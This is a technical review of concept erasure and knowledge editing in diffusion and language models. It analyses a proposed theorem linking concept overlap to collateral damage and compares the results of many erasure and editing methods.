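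As a further control, researchers could reserve the same number of parameters for a random selection of articles, train the model in the same way, and then make it forget biology. If the damage to its other knowledge still fell, something other than separating biology would be responsible.

There was also only one model at each level of masking. The five random seeds apply to the unlearning, not the original training, so they don't measure how much two models trained in the same way would differ. This matters more for exceptions such as the 20% model than for the contrast between the two groups. The models are tiny by current standards.

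### Why ordinary models have similar ripple curves

The results appear to conflict with the nearly identical ripple curves that Rinberg and colleagues found in several language models. If entanglement affects the damage, one might expect the curves to differ between models.

Both findings could be correct if entanglement hardly varies between ordinary models, which are trained on similar text and without any method designed to keep biology separate. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, WGA also caused similar amounts of collateral damage in the three more entangled models, and a difference appeared only after masked training had separated biology much further. Ordinary models may all be about as entangled as those three.

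This is an inference, because Rinberg and colleagues did not measure entanglement, and some of the evidence from CLaRE counts against it. In GPT-J, the most connected fact had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others, whereas in Llama 3 the highest number was 89. Cosines are hard to compare between models, since one model's activations may point in more similar directions than another's. But the gap is a reason not to assume that all ordinary models are equally entangled.

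The evidence that the curves are identical is also limited, because Rinberg and colleagues compared the models each method produced without adjusting for how much each model had forgotten.

Researchers could test the proposed reconciliation by applying the entanglement measures from the masked-training experiment to the models that Rinberg and colleagues used. They could also measure ripple curves in the six masked models, using questions simple enough for models of that size. If entanglement affects how unlearning spreads, the curves should differ between the more entangled and the more separated models even when the unlearning method is the same.

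## A proposed lower limit on damage in image models

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a theorem meant to cover every method of erasing a concept from an image model. It sets a minimum on how much a reliable erasure must disturb other concepts, and the minimum rises with the overlap between those concepts' activations and the target's. This is a different kind of evidence from that of Wybitul and colleagues, who trained a set of language models that differ in how entangled their concepts are. Nobody has yet done the same with image models.

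Other papers had already described a trade-off between erasing a concept reliably and preserving others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, call it the robustness–retention trade-off, and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) warns that tuning an erasure only to resist recovery suppresses adjacent concepts. If the theorem holds, the trade-off is unavoidable wherever concepts overlap.

### The quantities in the theorem

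Let $\Phi_\theta(p)$ be the activation that model $\theta$ computes for prompt $p$ at one chosen layer and denoising step. A concept's activation region is the set of activations for prompts whose pictures show the concept:

$$\mathcal{R}_c = \{\Phi_\theta(p) : \text{the picture drawn for } p \text{ shows } c\}$$

Wang and colleagues thicken each region by adding every point within a distance $\rho$ of it, which gives $\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}$. For a target $u$, the overlap coefficient is the fraction of the thickened region's volume that other concepts also occupy:

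$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} \mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

An erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if the edited model $\hat\theta$ draws the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, including indirect ones. The preservation error $\gamma$ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts, averaged over their prompts with each concept counting equally:

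$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{-u}}\big\lVert \Phi_{\hat\theta}(p) - \Phi_\theta(p)\big\rVert < \gamma$$

The theorem states that

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa\,(1 - \varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ is a smoothness constant, the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change per unit of change in the activation. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can have both $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$.

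### The proof, with numbers

The proof starts from smoothness, meaning that the probability of producing a horse changes by at most $L$ for each unit the activation moves. A prompt in the horse region produced a horse before the edit and must produce one with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. The probability therefore falls by at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so the activation must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every horse activation must move by at least $0.95/0.174 \approx 5.5$.

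Next, the proof assumes that at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations inside the overlap. For "horse", the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.81. Finally, it assumes that activations in the overlap move at least as far as the horse activations. The average movement for other concepts is then at least $0.81 \times 5.5 = 4.4$. For "castle", with an estimated $\kappa$ of 0.27, the minimum is 1.5.

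The theorem also separately assumes that erasure moves the target's activations by some minimum distance, but for the target's own prompts this already follows from smoothness. A smaller flaw is that the first step treats a horse as certain for every prompt in the horse region, even though a prompt belongs to that region if one sampled picture shows a horse. If the probability of a horse was only 0.6, the minimum movement is $(0.6-\varepsilon)/L$.

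### Nearby activations need not move together

The last step of the proof is the weakest. Wang and colleagues use continuity to extend the minimum movement from the horse region to everything within $\rho$ of it. Horse activations have to move because the edit has to remove the horses, but a donkey prompt never produced a horse, so smoothness doesn't require its activation to move at all. A small example shows that continuity isn't enough to justify the extension.

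Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first records the setting and runs from 0 to 10. The second records the animal, with horses at 0 and donkeys at 0.1. The probability of drawing a horse falls steadily from 1 at 0 to 0 at 0.1, so the smoothness constant is 10. If $\rho = 1$, the two thickened regions nearly coincide and $\kappa$ is about 0.95. According to the theorem, a perfect erasure must then move donkey activations by at least 0.095 on average.

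But an edit could move each horse activation to the donkey position in the same setting and leave every donkey activation where it was. The model would then draw donkeys instead of horses, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The edit can also be continuous, with the movement shrinking gradually from 0.1 at the horses to 0 at the donkeys.

The example satisfies the theorem's stated assumptions, so the bound does not follow from them. The bound also requires that an edit move a neighbour's activation about as far as it moves the target's. Many real edits do roughly this, but the calculation for a single matrix showed that an edit can leave a close neighbour unchanged as long as the target's key is not a mixture of the protected keys.

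Wang and colleagues' estimate of $\kappa$ can't rule out such a separation. They run 50 prompt templates for each concept, changing only the concept word, and measure the fraction of the target's activations that lie close to some neighbour's activation. "Close" means within the median distance between two of the target's own activations. Two horse prompts usually differ in their setting, and this may change the activation more than replacing the horse with a donkey in the same field. The estimate could then be high even if one direction in the layer perfectly separated the two animals.

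### From a share of volume to a share of prompts

The coefficient $\kappa$ is a fraction of the target's region, but the proof needs a fraction of the other concepts' prompts. Wang and colleagues connect the two with an explicit extra assumption in their appendix, which they say holds if activations are spread roughly evenly over each region.

Even when the other concepts' prompts are spread evenly, the share that falls in the overlap can be much smaller than the overlap's share of the horse region. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 1, of which 0.8 overlaps with other concepts, and those concepts together fill a volume of 20. Only 4% of their prompts (0.8/20) then fall in the overlap, although it makes up 80% of the horse region.

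The classifier's 65 labels give a more realistic example. "Horse" has seven neighbours among the other 64 concepts, and Wang and colleagues find that its overlap with the rest is negligible. Even if every prompt for a neighbour fell in the overlap, those prompts would make up only 7/64 of the total, or 11%. The assumption is more plausible for an average over the neighbours alone, which is what the experiments measure.

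The share of volume that two regions have in common can also shrink sharply as dimensions increase, and the probed layer has 1,280. Two discs of radius 1 with centres 0.5 apart share 69% of their area, but balls with the same radius and separation in 1,280 dimensions share less than a million-billionth of their volume. The estimate, a share of sampled activations, can therefore be large when the theorem's volume ratio is close to zero. Defining overlap as the share of other concepts' prompts that land near the target's activations would solve both problems.

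### One layer among many

A network might separate horses from donkeys in a layer that nobody measured. Wang and colleagues accept that one layer doesn't determine the picture, partly because a U-Net has skip connections, which carry activations from early layers directly to late ones. They therefore let $L$ account for the rest of the network. This keeps the inequality valid but weakens it, since the bound falls as $L$ rises. If the picture depends mostly on other layers, the bound may be close to zero.

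Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found signs of this in the same version of Stable Diffusion. They needed strong interventions in the middle block to control where objects appeared, and they suspect that skip connections carried information around the block.

The middle block may also represent different animals especially similarly. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, broke the activations of the newer model SDXL into reusable features. One feature in its middle block was among the ten most important for each of cats, dogs and horses, and was active over the animal's body. They also found that activity related to a concept shifts from an early block towards the middle and later blocks as denoising proceeds. Some single layers still have a strong influence. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image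 Generative Models* (2024), changing the prompt at one cross-attention layer could change which person or object the model drew.

Wang and colleagues repeated their estimates at five other layers and found similar rankings of the five main targets, with rank correlations of at least 0.80. The estimates varied widely across layers, from 0.48 to 0.86 for "horse" and from 0 to 0.39 for "castle". Even if two concepts overlap at every layer, the layers together may still distinguish them, because different prompts may overlap at each layer.

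The estimate also depends on the denoising step. At step 25 of 50, the estimate for "castle" is 0.27, far below those for the animals. At step 10 it is 0.77, almost the same as for horse (0.80), cat (0.81) and bear (0.81). Tinaz and colleagues could predict the rough layout of a picture during the first step, and by the middle of the process they could no longer move its objects. The overlap around "castle" may therefore be much greater for an edit that acts early than the main estimate suggests.

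### Smoothness after an edit

To test smoothness, Wang and colleagues changed prompts in four ways, for instance by replacing "horse" with "stallion" or moving the horse from a field to a beach. They compared the change in activation with the change in the probability of the concept. The smallest constant that fit all of the hundreds of pairs they tried was 0.174. An untested pair could require a larger constant, which would lower the bound.

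They acknowledge that they ran this test only on the unedited model. The proof, however, compares the original model with the edited one on the same prompt, and smoothness could fail badly in that comparison. For example, an edit to layers after the measured one could remove every horse from the images without changing the measured activation.

One of the paper's own methods, SEOT, comes close to this. It changes the prompt's text vectors while the model is running, and it removed castles from 98% of pictures made from direct prompts. But its effect at the chosen layer was too small to detect, so the paper left it out of the main measurements of movement. To fit such a case, $L$ would have to be very large.

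The evidence from weight edits is more favourable. Six methods that erased "horse" moved its activations by about 6 to 16 on average. All six moved the activations for pony, donkey and deer further than those for castle and car. TRUST moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horse, 8.8 for the related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated concepts. These averages are consistent with the predicted minimum of 5.5, but the premise applies to every horse prompt, not just the average one.

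*Smooth Diffusion* (2023) points out that ordinary training of diffusion models doesn't guarantee smoothness even for the starting noise, where a small change can alter the picture a lot.

### Limits that rest on other premises

An earlier theorem shows that a cost of erasure need not come from overlap. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers removing a concept such as gender from a set of stored representations $X$. If the new representations $Z$ contain no information about the concept $A$, the information they keep is limited by

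$$I(Z;X) \leq H(X \mid A)$$

Suppose there are eight equally likely words, four in each of two groups. Identifying a word takes three bits of information, one of which is its group. Perfectly erasing the group leaves at most two bits. The groups in this theorem do not overlap, and the unavoidable loss is the information about the concept itself. The theorem doesn't imply that erasing a concept must damage a neighbouring one.

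*BARRIER* (2026) focuses on the preservation side of the trade-off and proves that wider protective margins outside the region to forget leave less room for erasure inside it. The proof does not guarantee that the target has been erased.

### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

Wang and colleagues ran experiments that are evidence whether or not the proof holds. They erased five main targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen methods. For each target, they generated 100 images from direct prompts, 100 to 235 from indirect prompts, and 50 for each neighbour and control. The table gives percentages averaged over the targets.

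| Method | What it changes | Target removed, direct prompts | Neighbours preserved | Controls preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | activations during drawing | 78 | 59 | 89 |
| EraseDiff | weights | 79 | 73 | 96 |
| UCE | weights, by formula | 81 | 89 | 99 |
| ESD | weights | 81 | 81 | 97 |
| SEOT | text vectors | 83 | 85 | 99 |
| SAFREE | text vectors and denoising | 91 | 65 | 86 |
| SalUn | weights | 94 | 58 | 90 |
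| TRUST | selected weights | 94 | 76 | 98 |
| AdvUnlearn | weights, with adversarial prompts | 99 | 72 | 99 |
| RECE | weights, by formula | 99 | 56 | 94 |
| CPE | small added modules | 100 | 72 | 100 |
| SLD | denoising | 100 | 59 | 89 |
| STEREO | weights, with adversarial prompts | 100 | 18 | 71 |

No method averages both above 90 on erasure and above 80 on neighbour preservation, though TRUST comes closest. CPE, TRUST and SAFREE were designed to limit harm to other concepts, but they still show this trade-off.

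An edit can damage related concepts even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Neither SLD nor SEOT changes the weights, but SEOT preserved neighbouring concepts much better. However, indirect prompts brought the target back in 24.5% of SEOT's images, compared with only 0.5% of SLD's.

The thresholds of 90 and 80 are round numbers that don't come from the theorem. The theorem bounds how far activations move, not picture quality, and a neighbour's activation can move without spoiling its picture. SEOT and AdvUnlearn pass both thresholds on "castle", and ESD passes both on "snake", one of five targets added later. No published result for a single target passes both where the estimated $\kappa$ is 0.52 or higher.

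The difference between neighbours and controls is better evidence of shared structure than the trade-off is. Twelve of the thirteen methods kept controls above 85%, and all thirteen damaged neighbours more than controls.

### Whether damage grows with overlap

Wang and colleagues tested four of the methods on the five added targets, which fill most of the gap between "castle" and the animals. The next table combines both sets. Its last four columns are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

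| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours, AdvUnlearn | Neighbours, ESD | Neighbours, STEREO | Controls, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 83 | 83 | 32 | 96 |
| snake | 0.37 | not tested | 81 | 25 | 96 |
| fish | 0.52 | not tested | 79 | 23 | 38 |
| tree | 0.63 | not tested | 82 | 27 | 32 |
| butterfly | 0.66 | not tested | 78 | 19 | 68 |
| cat | 0.77 | 72 | 87 | 28 | 90 |
| horse | 0.81 | 71 | 81 | 15 | 27 |
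| bear | 0.82 | 67 | 58 | 14 | 77 |
| car | 0.83 | not tested | 74 | 16 | 75 |
| dog | 0.89 | 63 | 94 | 1.8 | 64 |

For STEREO, neighbour preservation falls with each increase in the estimated $\kappa$ across the five main targets, from 32% for castle to 1.8% for dog. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between preservation and $\kappa$ is about −0.8. For ESD the correlation is only about −0.15, and dog, the most entangled target, had the best-preserved neighbours. However, ESD still left dogs in 25% of the pictures from direct prompts, and the theorem predicts more damage for more entangled targets only when the erasure is equally strong.

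STEREO's results partly reflect general damage. After it erased "horse", the model kept only 27% of its accuracy on the controls. The gap between controls and neighbours was 64 points for "castle" and 62 for "dog". AdvUnlearn gives a cleaner comparison because it kept controls at 98% or more. It removed at least 96% of every main target under direct prompts, but its neighbour preservation fell steadily from 83% to 63% as the overlap rose.

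Some of that fall may occur because the neighbours include kinds of the target, and losing those is partly a success. Kinds of the target make up one of the five neighbours for "cat", four of the seven for "horse", four of the five for "bear" and all five for "dog". Targets with a larger share also have a larger $\kappa$.

The choice of neighbours also affects $\kappa$. Mares cover 78% of the horse activations, compared with 41% for donkeys, 30% for zebras and 22% for mules. An estimate based only on donkeys, zebras and mules would be between 0.41 and 0.81.

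The added targets help to separate the two explanations. Every neighbour of "snake" is a snake and every neighbour of "car" is a kind of car or van, but STEREO preserved 25% of the snake neighbours and 16% of the car neighbours. The trend among the added targets is weak, though. Averaged over four methods, neighbour preservation falls only from 65% for snake to 59% for car. Some of the underlying figures are also hard to reconcile. After SalUn erased "butterfly", fewer than 1% of the neighbour and control pictures were recognisable, yet the reported preservation scores are 73% for neighbours and 94% for controls.

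### Measuring the movement of activations

Because the theorem concerns activations, Wang and colleagues also measured how far five weight-editing methods moved the neighbours' activations. STEREO moved them by 76 on average for castle and by 233 to 257 for the four animals. These numbers are much larger than the earlier ones because they didn't average the activations over the image. The rank correlation between movement and the estimated $\kappa$ was 1.0 for ESD, 0.9 for STEREO, 0.7 for AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff, and 0.1 for SalUn.

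However, they measured the movement at a later layer than the one used for these estimates of $\kappa$. At the later layer, castle has a slightly higher $\kappa$ than cat (0.39 against 0.36), although STEREO moved cat's neighbours three times as far as castle's. When $\kappa$ is also estimated at that layer, the correlations fall to 0.8 for ESD, 0.6 for STEREO, 0.5 for AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff, and −0.1 for SalUn.

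The mismatch matters more for the paper's strongest quantitative claim. If STEREO operated exactly at the bound, dividing $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)$ by the movement would give the same $L$ for every target. The reported variation in $L$ is only 7.8%, but the implied $L$ varies more than threefold when both quantities come from the same layer. The measurements support a general tendency for damage to rise with overlap, but not the theorem's exact proportionality.

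### SDXL, FLUX and other kinds of concept

On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested three targets with ESD. Neighbour preservation was 91% for cat, 85% for castle and 77% for dog. Their estimated $\kappa$ values were 0.65, 0.72 and 0.92, so preservation fell as $\kappa$ rose, as predicted. With three targets, this order would occur by chance one time in six. The result is more convincing because dog had the most damage despite being the least thoroughly erased, and a weaker edit would normally do less damage.

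FLUX has no separate cross-attention to measure. A substitute estimate was near 1 for every target, but it was also near 1 for an unrelated pair, an aeroplane and a teapot, so it couldn't be used to tell related concepts from unrelated ones. The damage was still selective. After ESD erased dog, cat or castle, the model kept 36 to 41% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts and at least 95% on controls.

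When ESD erased dogs roughly equally from both models, it preserved 94% of neighbours in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 36% in FLUX. This gap may come from the choice of weights to edit rather than from the architecture. The FLUX version of ESD froze the weights that process text in the joint attention layers, so in those layers it changed only how the model processes the unfinished image. That may have spread the edit further, as it did with ESD-u.

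Wang and colleagues tested only objects as targets, not artistic styles, real people or harmful content. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) compares erasure with preservation for celebrities, styles and nudity, but it measures preservation on non-target pictures in general, so it can't show whether overlap predicts the damage.

Styles may be especially hard to describe with activation regions. Lei and Yao found that styles depend on qualities such as colour, lighting and texture across the whole picture. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened five styles further but didn't remove them completely.

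### Overlap in the text encoder

Some of the overlap might already be present in the text vectors before image generation starts. Wang and colleagues applied their estimate to the text encoders CLIP, which SDXL uses, and T5, which FLUX uses.

In SDXL's CLIP vectors, nine of ten concepts had an estimated $\kappa$ of 1 and castle had 0. In the image network, which draws the picture, the estimates were 0.72 for horse, 0.68 for car, 0.60 for dog and 0 for the other seven. This suggests the image network can separate concepts that lie close together in the text vectors. But the estimates depend heavily on which concepts are available as neighbours. Cat's estimate was 0 in this comparison but 0.65 with its full list of candidate neighbours.

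In T5, the estimate was 0 for all five main targets at all four layers tested. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the estimate counts overlap only with concepts that first pass a distance test, and in T5 none did. The nearest concepts were sensible, such as puppy for dog and pony for horse, but their distances were 1.6 to 3 times the cutoff. The cutoff depends on the distances between all the concepts in the target's list. If the names of dog breeds are close together in T5 and the general word "dog" is slightly apart, "dog" would fail the test however much its meaning overlapped with theirs.

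If T5 keeps these concepts apart, the selective damage in FLUX must arise mainly in the image network. Wang and colleagues conclude only that entanglement there need not come from the text encoder, and that its source probably depends on both parts of the model. Their comparison changes the encoder, the image network and the way they average activations at once. Training the same image network once with each encoder would separate these influences.

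Even well-separated words can mix within a prompt. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes that CLIP's attention layers let each word's vector pick up information from the words around it, so an edit at right angles to every other concept can still disturb them slightly. T5 spreads a concept across more of the prompt than CLIP does. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), masking the word "Snoopy" removed the character from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP. In FLUX, which uses T5, masking the concept's own words did not reliably remove it, and neither did masking the end of the prompt, because the other words also carried the concept.

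## Methods that try to confine an edit

In a single matrix, an edit changes another concept's value by the requested change multiplied by that concept's share. To limit the damage, an editor can request a smaller change or adjust the shares so that the change falls where it does less harm. Researchers have tried both approaches in image and language models.

### Choosing what replaces the target

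When Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements, a close relative of the target worked best. Choosing one by hand is impractical for a long list of targets, so they automated the search in a method called Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). Let $\epsilon_0$ be the original model's noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta$ the edited model's, $e$ the target and $r$ the replacement. AGE solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{r}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(e) - \epsilon_0(r)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_0(r)\rVert^2$$

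The program looks for the replacement that maximises this sum, then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum, and repeats. The first term is small for synonyms, so the search avoids them, since replacing the target with a synonym barely erases it. The second term is large if the edit has already disturbed the replacement, which usually means the replacement is closely related to the target. The first term alone would favour the most distant concept available, so the choice depends on $\lambda$ and on the vocabulary the program searches. The replacement can also be a blend of several words.

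Training also reduces the second term, so AGE repairs the related concept it has just selected. This repair may contribute as much to AGE's results as the choice of replacement does.

Bui and colleagues tested methods by erasing five objects and checking five others. AGE removed the targets from 95.7% of pictures and kept the other objects recognisable in 95.6%, almost as many as before the edit. AP, the next best method for preservation, removed the targets from 96.1% and kept the others recognisable in 79.9%. These objects have little in common (a church, a parachute, a fish), so the result shows that AGE does less general damage, not that it protects neighbours better. The evidence about neighbours comes from the comparison of seven replacements.

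When erasing artists' styles, AGE preserved other styles slightly better than AP but erased the target styles less thoroughly. For nudity, AGE selected replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". At a medium detection threshold, nudity remained in 1.5% of pictures with AGE and 1.7% with AP, but AP did better at the most sensitive threshold.

Replacing a concept with a closely related one reduces the damage to other concepts, but this only works if the related concept is acceptable. For example, someone who wants no dogs in a model's pictures can't replace one breed with another.

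### Null-space projection in language models

When an edit corrects a fact, the new answer is fixed, but the editor can still restrict the direction of the update. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a null-space projection, which removes any part of the update that would act on a set of protected keys.

They collect the keys for 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that those keys hardly use. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto those directions. If the keys don't use them at all, then $PK_0 = 0$, and any update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the protected values unchanged:

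$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

For a first edit to a single fact, their solution gives

$$\hat W k - W k = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T} P\, k}{1 + k_*^{T} P\, k_*}$$

This is the UCE formula with $P$ in place of $C_P^{-1}$. A protected key has a share of exactly zero, but there is no guarantee for keys outside the protected set.

Suppose the target is a horse with the key $(1, 0, 0)$, and the editor protects only the donkey, at $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. The projection removes the part of the horse's key that points towards the donkey:

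$$Pk_* = (1, 0, 0) - 0.8\,(0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.36, -0.48, 0)$$

The table gives each animal's change as a fraction of the horse's. The keys are invented.

| Animal | Key | No constraint | Donkey protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| donkey | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| mule | (0.7, 0.6, 0.39) | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| pony | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| zebra | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 1.60 |

The mule changes less because it resembles the donkey, but the pony changes as much as before. The zebra now changes more than the horse does, so part of the unintended change has moved to an unprotected concept. This is the same effect as in the earlier two-dimensional example, but here the constraint is exact.

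The constraint also can't separate two facts that share a key, such as DiCaprio's citizenship and his year of birth. Protecting that key would block an edit to his citizenship, but without protection the edit could also change his year of birth.

In practice, even the protected facts aren't perfectly safe. With 100,000 keys in a space of far fewer dimensions, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{T}$ is at most 0.01. The guarantee then becomes a limit on the total change at the protected keys:

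$$\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert^2 \leq 0.01\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

An edit needs a larger update when little of the target's key lies in the unused directions, and a larger update can do more damage.

### How well the projection works

Fang and colleagues tried to edit 2,000 false facts into Llama 3. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On questions about closely related subjects, the score fell from 89.5% before the edits to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The projection thus reduces the damage without weakening the edit, but the score still fell by more than 20 points, when in theory the output for protected knowledge should not change.

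On ZsRE, another set of facts, the corresponding score did not fall (31.9% before and 32.6% after). Its test questions are outside the scope of the edit and less closely related to it than those in the first set. This would be expected if a random sample of Wikipedia facts protects general knowledge better than it protects knowledge closely related to the target.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores, including the drop on related subjects. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which Fang and colleagues had not tested, 91.7% of the edits succeeded and the score on related subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. When they extended the series to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and changed how they refused unsafe requests.

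AlphaEdit computes the protected directions once, from a fixed sample, and only a limited number of directions are unused. A long series of edits may use them all up.

### Orthogonal methods for image models

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. To erase nudity and violence, it protects the directions that ordinary image captions use most and confines the edit to the rest. A threshold sets how heavily captions can use a direction before HOSE protects it. The threshold is strict in the early layers, where small errors affect the picture most, and looser in most of the deeper layers.

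Their comparison of thresholds shows the trade-off. The middle column gives the number of exposed body parts that an automatic detector found. FID measures how much the statistics of a set of pictures differ from those of a reference set, and lower is better.

| Setting | Exposed body parts detected | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 560 | 32.6 |
| strict threshold in every layer | 178 | 31.3 |
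| HOSE | 116 | 34.9 |
| loose threshold in every layer | 54 | 40.3 |

A strict threshold weakens removal, while a loose one erases more but does more damage to other pictures. HOSE falls between the two. RECE, which has no such constraint, left slightly fewer exposed body parts (98) but had an FID of 40.4.

The constraint also makes some targets hard to remove. Erasing "parachute" lowered its detection rate by 97 percentage points, but erasing "cassette player" lowered its rate by only 56. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of its representation a cassette player shares with other electronic devices. In the formula, most of its key probably lies in protected directions, leaving the edit little to act on. Erasing "tench", a fish, also lowered the rates for churches and cassette players by 11 points each. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/36, which suggests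 that each of these drops was about four pictures out of 36.

In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce SuPLoRA, a method that protects the category the erased concepts belong to. Erasing many celebrities tends to spoil pictures of people in general, so SuPLoRA keeps each update at right angles to "person". The update is a product of two thin matrices, $AB$. The researchers choose $B$ so that $Bp = 0$ for the main directions $p$ of the category, then freeze it and train only $A$.

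After SuPLoRA was used to erase 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together, the model still drew 7.5% of the erased celebrities and 4.2% of the erased objects recognisably. It drew 83% of the celebrities and 65% of the objects it was meant to keep. With MACE, the model still drew 6.3% of the erased celebrities and 9.2% of the erased objects, and it kept 79% of the other celebrities and 51% of the other objects. SuPLoRA therefore did less damage to related concepts at a similar level of erasure.

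The choice of direction explains only part of this. In a further comparison, Tu and colleagues measured a CLIP score for pictures of the parent categories. The score was 25.19 when they trained both matrices freely, 26.08 when they froze a random $B$, and 26.21 when they froze the specially chosen one, so most of the gain came from training fewer parameters.

### Rotating the weights

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* introduces OCE, which multiplies a weight matrix by a rotation $Q$ instead of adding an update to it. A small experiment with pictures of cats motivated the method. Halving the weights hardly changed the cats, but rotating a whole layer changed what the model generated. Rotating each column separately ruined the pictures.

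A rotation preserves the length of every output and the angle between any two outputs:

$$(QWk)^{T}(QWk') = (Wk)^{T}(Wk')$$

This preserves the relations between concepts, but not the position of any particular concept. It also rules out a perfect replacement. If an edit must turn "horse" into "deer" and leave "deer" unchanged, the output for "horse" has to keep its original angle to the output for "deer", so the two can't coincide. OCE therefore looks for the best compromise, and according to the paper, the results can fall between the target and its replacement.

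The compromise works well in the paper's tests. When each of five everyday categories was erased in turn, the erased category was still recognisable in 4.6% of pictures on average. The other nine categories scored 98.7%, the same as before the edit. UCE also scored 98.5% on the other categories, so this test is probably too easy to reveal much damage.

Erasing 100 celebrities while keeping 100 others is harder. OCE left 3.4% of the targets and 94.4% of the others recognisable, compared with 97.5% of the others in the unedited model. SPEED left 5.2% of the targets and 92.7% of the others recognisable, and UCE left 58.7% and 76.8%. OCE preserved more of the others without weakening removal, although its FID on everyday scenes was about the same as SPEED's.

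### Protecting named neighbours in image models

An editor can look for the concepts most at risk and protect those instead of general knowledge. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do this without training. Their method, NLCE, compares the target with a large pool of terms, such as Wikipedia article titles. It discards abstract and rarely viewed terms and ranks the rest by visual similarity.

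The method then changes the cross-attention matrices with the operator

$$P_c = I - \beta P_F + \gamma P_N P_F$$

Here $P_F$ picks out the target's directions, with more weight on the important ones, and $P_N$ does the same for the neighbours. The second term weakens the target's directions, and the third adds back the part they share with the neighbours. During image generation, NLCE also finds the regions where traces of the target remain. It reduces the target's influence there and sets the activations to zero where the traces are strongest.

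Shi and colleagues erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time, and tested the model on other flowers or breeds. The table shows the percentage of pictures that were recognisable, averaged over the four targets. GLoCE is an earlier method that also confines the erasure to the region where the target appears.

| Method | Target | Other flowers or breeds |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 100 | 100 |
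| MACE | 2 | 50 |
| UCE | 9 | 56 |
| RECE | 0 | 67 |
| SLD | 6 | 69 |
| GLoCE | 59 | 76 |
| NLCE | 7 | 80 |

NLCE preserves other concepts best, partly because it removes some targets less completely. When it fully erased the target, as with the Alpine sea holly and the bluetick hound, it led the best other method that also did so by only 0.5 and 2.6 points. Its lead was much larger for the camellia and the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but it left those targets in 12% and 16% of pictures, while RECE left them in none.

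Even so, these averages are slightly better than 90% removal with 80% neighbour preservation, a combination that none of the thirteen methods Wang and colleagues tested reached. The targets and prompts differ, so this isn't evidence against their proposed lower limit, which in any case allows some damage. A test on related concepts that NLCE had not selected would show whether it shifts the damage to them.

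### Joint Neighborhood Optimization for facts

Editing one fact should change some related facts and leave others intact. Huang and colleagues try to do both at once with Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO). For each edit, they use logical rules to list the facts that should change, and they collect nearby facts to preserve. JNO then chooses new values jointly for the facts that should change, before any weights are updated.

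Their term for the similarity between two facts' keys is key-space coupling. It matters for the facts that should change because a single matrix has to produce all their new values. For any two of them,

$$\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert \leq \lVert \hat W\rVert\,\lVert k_i - k_j\rVert$$

where $\lVert \hat W\rVert$ is the most that the edited matrix can stretch any vector. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their new values are 5 apart, the matrix has to stretch some direction 50-fold. JNO therefore gives each pair a weight $s_{ij}$, which is close to $1/\lVert k_i - k_j\rVert^2$, and penalises different values for similar keys.

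Coupling with the preserved facts limits how far a value can move. Let $d_i$ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between key $k_i$ and any preserved key. If that preserved fact must not change at all and the update can stretch a vector by at most $B$, the value at $k_i$ can move by no more than

$$B\,\lVert k_i\rVert\sqrt{1 - d_i^2}$$

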